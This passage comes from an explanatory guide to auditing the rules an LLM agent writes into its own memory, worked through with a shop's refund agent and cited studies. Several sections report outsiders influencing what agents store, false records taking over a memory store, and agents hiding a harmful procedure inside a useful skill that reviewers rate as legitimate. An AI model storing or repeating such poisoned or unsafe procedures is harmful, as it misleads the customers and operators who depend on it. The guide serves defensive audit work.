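
The calculation weights all mistakes equally. If wrongly paying a refund cost the shop three times as much as wrongly refusing one, the 120 repairs would count as 360 and rule 17 would have a small net benefit.

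Narrowing the rule is better than arguing over those weights. If the shop adds "unless the item is faulty", and this prevents 280 of the harmful applications while keeping all the repairs, the agent makes 220 mistakes instead of 500. *When Should Agents Remember?* reports a similar pattern in a preliminary study. Broad lessons harmed other tasks more than specific lessons did, and narrowing could make some harmful lessons safer while keeping their benefit.

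### How long each rule would take to test

The shop doesn't know these numbers in advance. To find out whether rule 17 raises errors from 3% to 5%, it can run a withholding test. The number of decisions needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.03 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.95)}{(0.05-0.03)^2} \approx 1{,}500.$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the software withholds the rule half the time, the test needs 3,000 retrievals:

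| Group | Time for one test | Extra mistakes a month from one rule this harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | 2 months | 30 |
| Middle | 28 months | 2 |
| Rare | 50 years | 0.1 |

The shop should therefore run withholding tests on the busy rules, replay past cases for the middle group and read the rare ones. Even if all 200 rare rules were as harmful per use as rule 17, together they would cause 20 extra mistakes a month, fewer than rule 17 causes alone. But a rare rule about something expensive could still do serious harm, so the reading order should depend on consequences as well as breadth.

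Two months is also a favourable case, because detecting a rise from 3% to 4% would take about 5,300 decisions in each arm, or seven months for a busy rule. Withholding a rule in only a fifth of cases affects fewer customers if the rule turns out to be useful, but it extends the two-month test to almost three months.

### Nine steps and where they come from

The audit starts with cheap steps so that fewer rules reach the expensive ones. Each has a counterpart in a SOC:

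| Step | SOC routine | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory and provenance | rule files with author and dates | name the run, model and evidence, since there is no author to ask |
| 2. Retrieval log | alert counts for each rule | check whether the rule affected the decision |
| 3. Duplicates and conflicts | searches for redundant rules | compare the meaning of advice, not patterns |
| 4. Text review | reading the broadest exclusions first | also consider what a wrong decision would cost |
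| 5. Replay | running an edited rule on old logs | rerun whole tasks in a safe copy |
| 6. Withholding | running old and new versions of a rule side by side | choose at random, because a decision can be made only once |
| 7. Retirement | disabling a rule and keeping its text | keep the evidence and allow a second trial |
| 8. Derived rules | links between related rules | follow the affected runs as well |
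| 9. Next review date | expiry dates for exclusions | add events that bring the review forward |

### Inventory and provenance

Sigma is a good model for the inventory. According to *sigma_rust/rule.rs* on docs.rs, the source code of a program that reads Sigma rules, a rule can include an identifier, author, creation and modification dates, status and list of known false positives. A SOC analyst can sometimes ask the author what a rule was for, but the model that wrote an error rule retains no memory of writing it, and the team may since have replaced that model.

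The shop can't fill this gap afterwards. As Ding and colleagues point out, if nobody recorded provenance when the system wrote an entry, an audit can inspect only what the entry now contains. If 60 of the 400 rules have no source run, the shop can still read and test them, but it can't correct the records behind them.

Provenance also matters because people outside an organisation can influence what its system writes and keeps. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at length.

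An unknown origin doesn't prove that a rule is bad, though. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents that stored their own conclusions and later retrieved them. Marking where the records came from made a difference only when the marks corresponded to which records were true. The shop should review the 60 rules first, but it has no reason to retire them yet.

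### What the retrieval log leaves out

Software can count retrievals as easily as a sensor counts alerts. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in LLM agents, recommends also recording the request that triggered each retrieval, where the retrieved entries came from, whether those entries are still valid, and which actions or later entries they influenced.

The hard part of the audit is telling whether a stored rule influenced a decision. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) followed stored entries through 8,000 attempts to fix software bugs. Most of the entries that reached the agent were irrelevant, and agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the memory system. Success rates with memory were within 0.4 points of those without it. The outcome of a single run was also a poor guide to whether memory had helped, since 23.2% of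 the runs in which it helped still failed. Only 16 runs contained a harmful use, and five of those succeeded, so a team that looked only at failed decisions would miss such cases.

The shop can take 20 random retrievals of each busy rule, 400 in total, and have a reviewer read what the agent did. *MemoSync* (2026), which describes a memory tool for coding agents, uses four convenient verdicts:

- **Violated:** the agent did not follow the rule.
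- **Shaped:** the rule changed what the agent did.
- **Not applicable:** nothing in the task called for the rule.
- **No visible effect.**

"Shaped" is still only a reader's opinion, but if the rule had no visible effect in any of the 20 retrievals, it probably has a visible effect in fewer than about 14% of cases. The shop should then look at the rule's wording or retrieval before spending two months on a test.

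### Duplicates and conflicts

Four hundred rules form 79,800 pairs, too many for a person to read. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reduces the number by comparing only rules that share a category tag. If the shop's rules fall evenly into 20 categories, 3,800 pairs remain. An LLM then labels each pair as duplicate, nested, partly overlapping, conflicting or independent. The method misses duplicates that share no tag, so the shop should also compare rules that the system often retrieves together.

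SOCs have this problem on a smaller scale. *RuleGenie* (2025) describes an LLM system that finds redundant detection rules. It was tested on 2,347 Sigma rules, of which 139 were redundant, and 1,640 Splunk rules, of which 58 were. With a commercial model, it found more than 90% of the redundant rules, but roughly a third of its suggestions were wrong (65% precision), so a person should confirm each merger.

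Duplicates may be more common in an agent's instructions. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) estimates that 23.5% of the skills installed for coding agents have another skill in the same list that does the same job. At that rate, 94 of the shop's 400 rules would have a duplicate. But many of those skills came from copied collections, and a store that merges new lessons as it adds them should have fewer duplicates.

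The shop needs to finish this step before any withholding test, because a duplicate of rule 17 would hide the effect of withholding it.

Conflicts between rules should be resolved with evidence, because the majority can be wrong. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a check admitted new records only if they were consistent with the existing ones. False records were in the majority, and the check helped them grow to 99.3% of the store. If three rules say to refuse late returns of faulty goods and one says to accept them, the shop should consult its return policy.

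### Reading the rare rules

At ten minutes each, reading the 200 rare rules takes about 33 hours. Breadth and consequence decide the order, as in these invented examples:

| | Cheap to put right | Expensive to put right |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | "Put the day before the month in the German returns report." | "Send refunds for gift cards to the buyer, never to the recipient." |
| Broad | "Keep replies under 100 words." | "Repeat any action that fails.": read first |

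Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could judge the breadth of an exclusion from its text, but the phrase "any action that fails" has no fixed meaning. The reviewer has to think of situations in which software might retrieve the rule and check whether the advice would be right in each. A refund that times out is enough to show that this rule is dangerous.

Even a careful reviewer can miss an unsafe rule when only reading it. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge rated how legitimate unsafe skills looked. Skills from two methods averaged about 3.9 out of 5, where a 4 meant that only a security-focused reviewer would be likely to object. The few rare rules that are both broad and expensive are therefore also worth a handful of trial runs, on invented cases if the log contains none.

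### Replaying the middle group

Chance differences between runs could easily hide a harmful middle-group rule's effect when last month's decisions are rerun with and without it. A rule in that group was retrieved about 106 times last month, and one exactly like rule 17 would spoil only about three of those decisions and repair one.

The shop can learn more from cases it chooses on purpose. *When Should Agents Remember?* describes a system that tests each new rule on three kinds of case, and the same division suits an old one:

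1. **Cases it should help with**, such as late returns of goods that work.
2. **Cases that look similar but need different treatment**, such as late returns of faulty goods.
3. **Cases that the agent already handles correctly.**

Replaying ten cases of each kind for all 180 rules, once with the rule and once without it, takes 10,800 runs. At the price of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, that would cost about $1,280. The shop can then repeat only the cases in which the two results differ. Because the cases aren't a random sample, the replay can expose a fault but can't measure how often customers encounter it.

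When a replay shows that a rule caused harm, the system in *Remembering Is Not Enough* by Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) first checks whether the case met the rule's stated conditions. If it didn't, the system keeps the advice and may add a situation in which to avoid it. The system rewrites the advice only if the case met those conditions and an LLM can identify a specific defect. Without this check, a sound rule could lose useful content because software retrieved it for the wrong case.

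Their replay gives a team of agents either one rule or none. The shop's version should keep the other four rules in both runs, because the agent normally reads all five together.

### Withholding the busy rules

Testing all 20 busy rules at once would take two months, but the average decision retrieves three of them, so the agent would work without about half of its most-used advice. Testing them one at a time would take more than three years. Testing four at a time is a compromise that takes ten months. The rules that looked doubtful in the earlier steps should go first, except those too risky to withhold from live decisions.

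Someone also has to check whether each decision was right. At two minutes each, 3,000 decisions take 100 hours per rule. The shop can reduce this time by using its payment records and complaints, as long as it waits long enough for complaints to arrive and treats both groups alike.

For rule 17, suppose the results match the expected rates exactly:

| | Decisions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 1,500 | 75 (5%) |
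| Without the rule | 1,500 | 45 (3%) |

The difference is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.4. That is good evidence of harm for one planned test. With 20 tests, however, the shop should expect one rule to look significantly different by chance even if none had any effect. Correcting strictly for this would require about 2,860 decisions in each arm, or nearly four months per rule. It would be quicker to use the ordinary limit and read the spoiled decisions before acting. If most of the extra mistakes are refusals of faulty goods, that pattern would help explain the difference, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce it.

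### Retiring a rule for poor results or for safety

The shop now retires rule 17 and keeps its text, its results and the spoiled decisions. Security vendors also keep old rules visible. Elastic's *Deprecated prebuilt detection rules* lists withdrawn rules with "Deprecated" in front of their names. Emerging Threats' *Rule States and Support Tiers* explains that even "deleted" rules stay in the published set, switched off and unsupported. A rule it calls "retired" can still run, but with less support. A retired error rule should no longer influence the agent, so the software must stop putting it into the agent's context.

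A two-month test is too slow for a rule that may cause serious harm. Mao and colleagues studied agents that saved a harmful procedure inside a useful skill and then repeated it during innocent tasks. Their countermeasure uses these thresholds:

| What the system checks | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Harmful uses | retire after two |
| Estimated risk, from 0 to 1 | retire at 0.6 or more |
| Estimated usefulness | retire below 0.35, after at least two observations |
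| Size of the active store | at most 32 skills |

The harm threshold worked as intended. With retirement on, agents never again retrieved any of the 169 skills that had reached two harmful uses, whereas they retrieved 144 of 150 such skills again with it off. But in the final test, retirement reduced harmful outcomes only from 8 to 6 in 150 tasks, while the number of tasks that agents completed fell from 91 to 61.

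The shop shouldn't copy these numbers without changing how it counts. Mao and colleagues' system counts a harmful outcome against every retrieved skill. Suppose one refund in 1,000 goes to the wrong person for reasons unrelated to the rules. A harmless rule that is retrieved often would collect two such outcomes in about six weeks, while one that is rarely retrieved would take 33 years. The shop should count only harmful applications that a reviewer has confirmed, and for a rule about payments it should act on the first.

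Two observations are also very little evidence of a rule's usefulness. If usefulness meant the share of successful decisions, a rule with a true success rate of 60% would fail twice in a row 16% of the time.

A variant of the system reduces the damage from such mistakes. It first moves a risky skill down the retrieval ranking, then puts it in a reversible quarantine, and retires it only if the evidence becomes strong. In the final test, agents with this variant completed 78 of 150 tasks and caused harm in 8. If the shop confirmed a single misdirected refund, quarantine would be a sensible response while somebody investigates.

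### Derived rules and the next review

Sigma's format has a field for related rules, which can show that a rule was derived from another, replaces it, merges several, has a new identifier or is similar to another. With these links, the shop could find any rule that names rule 17 as a source. It also has to search the runs that had rule 17 in context.

Suppose the search finds rule 212, "Stay firm when customers dispute the 30-day limit." The agent wrote it from conversations in which customers with faulty goods were right to complain. The shop disables the rule and corrects the recorded results of those conversations.

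The narrower version of rule 17 becomes rule 401, with its own record:

```
Rule 401         On trial since 1 November
Advice           Decline refunds requested more than 30 days after
                 purchase, unless the item is faulty.
Use when         A customer wants to return an item, and the
                 purchase date is known.
Expected effect  Fewer late refunds, no refusals of faulty goods
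Checked against  Payment records and complaints after 30 days
Origin           Rule 17, written by model A after run 8114
                 Narrowed by a person after the withholding test
Outside material Customer's message in run 8114
Rests on         Return policy, version 3
Related          Replaces 17. Rule 212 withdrawn for review.
Risk             Broad. A wrong refusal is cheap to put right.
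Replay           30 new cases: 4 repaired, 0 spoiled
Withholding      Half of retrievals, 1 November to 31 December
Confirmed harm   0
Next review      31 January, or sooner if the return policy or
                 the model changes
```

The fields for advice, conditions, expected effect and checking follow *When Should Agents Remember?*, which requires all four before a rule can enter the store. These fields make a vague rule easy to spot, because nobody can fill in the expected effect of "be careful with refunds". The replay uses new cases, not the spoiled decisions that suggested the exclusion. The review is in January to leave 30 days for complaints after the test ends.

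The "Rests on" field lets the shop react to a change before the next review date. If the shop extends its return limit to 60 days, a search for the return policy will find rule 401. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a system that records what each stored verdict depends on and consults those reasons before reusing it. The system was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer checks in the main test, provided the agent had recorded the reasons.

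The schedule for the other rules can follow the three groups. The shop can replay the middle group again whenever it changes the model, and retest the busiest rules when the replay suggests a difference. Reading 17 rare rules a month takes just under three hours and covers all 200 in a year. New rules should get their first review within weeks. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the timing of verified information mattered more than its amount, because the first few steps largely determined whether true or false records took over the store.
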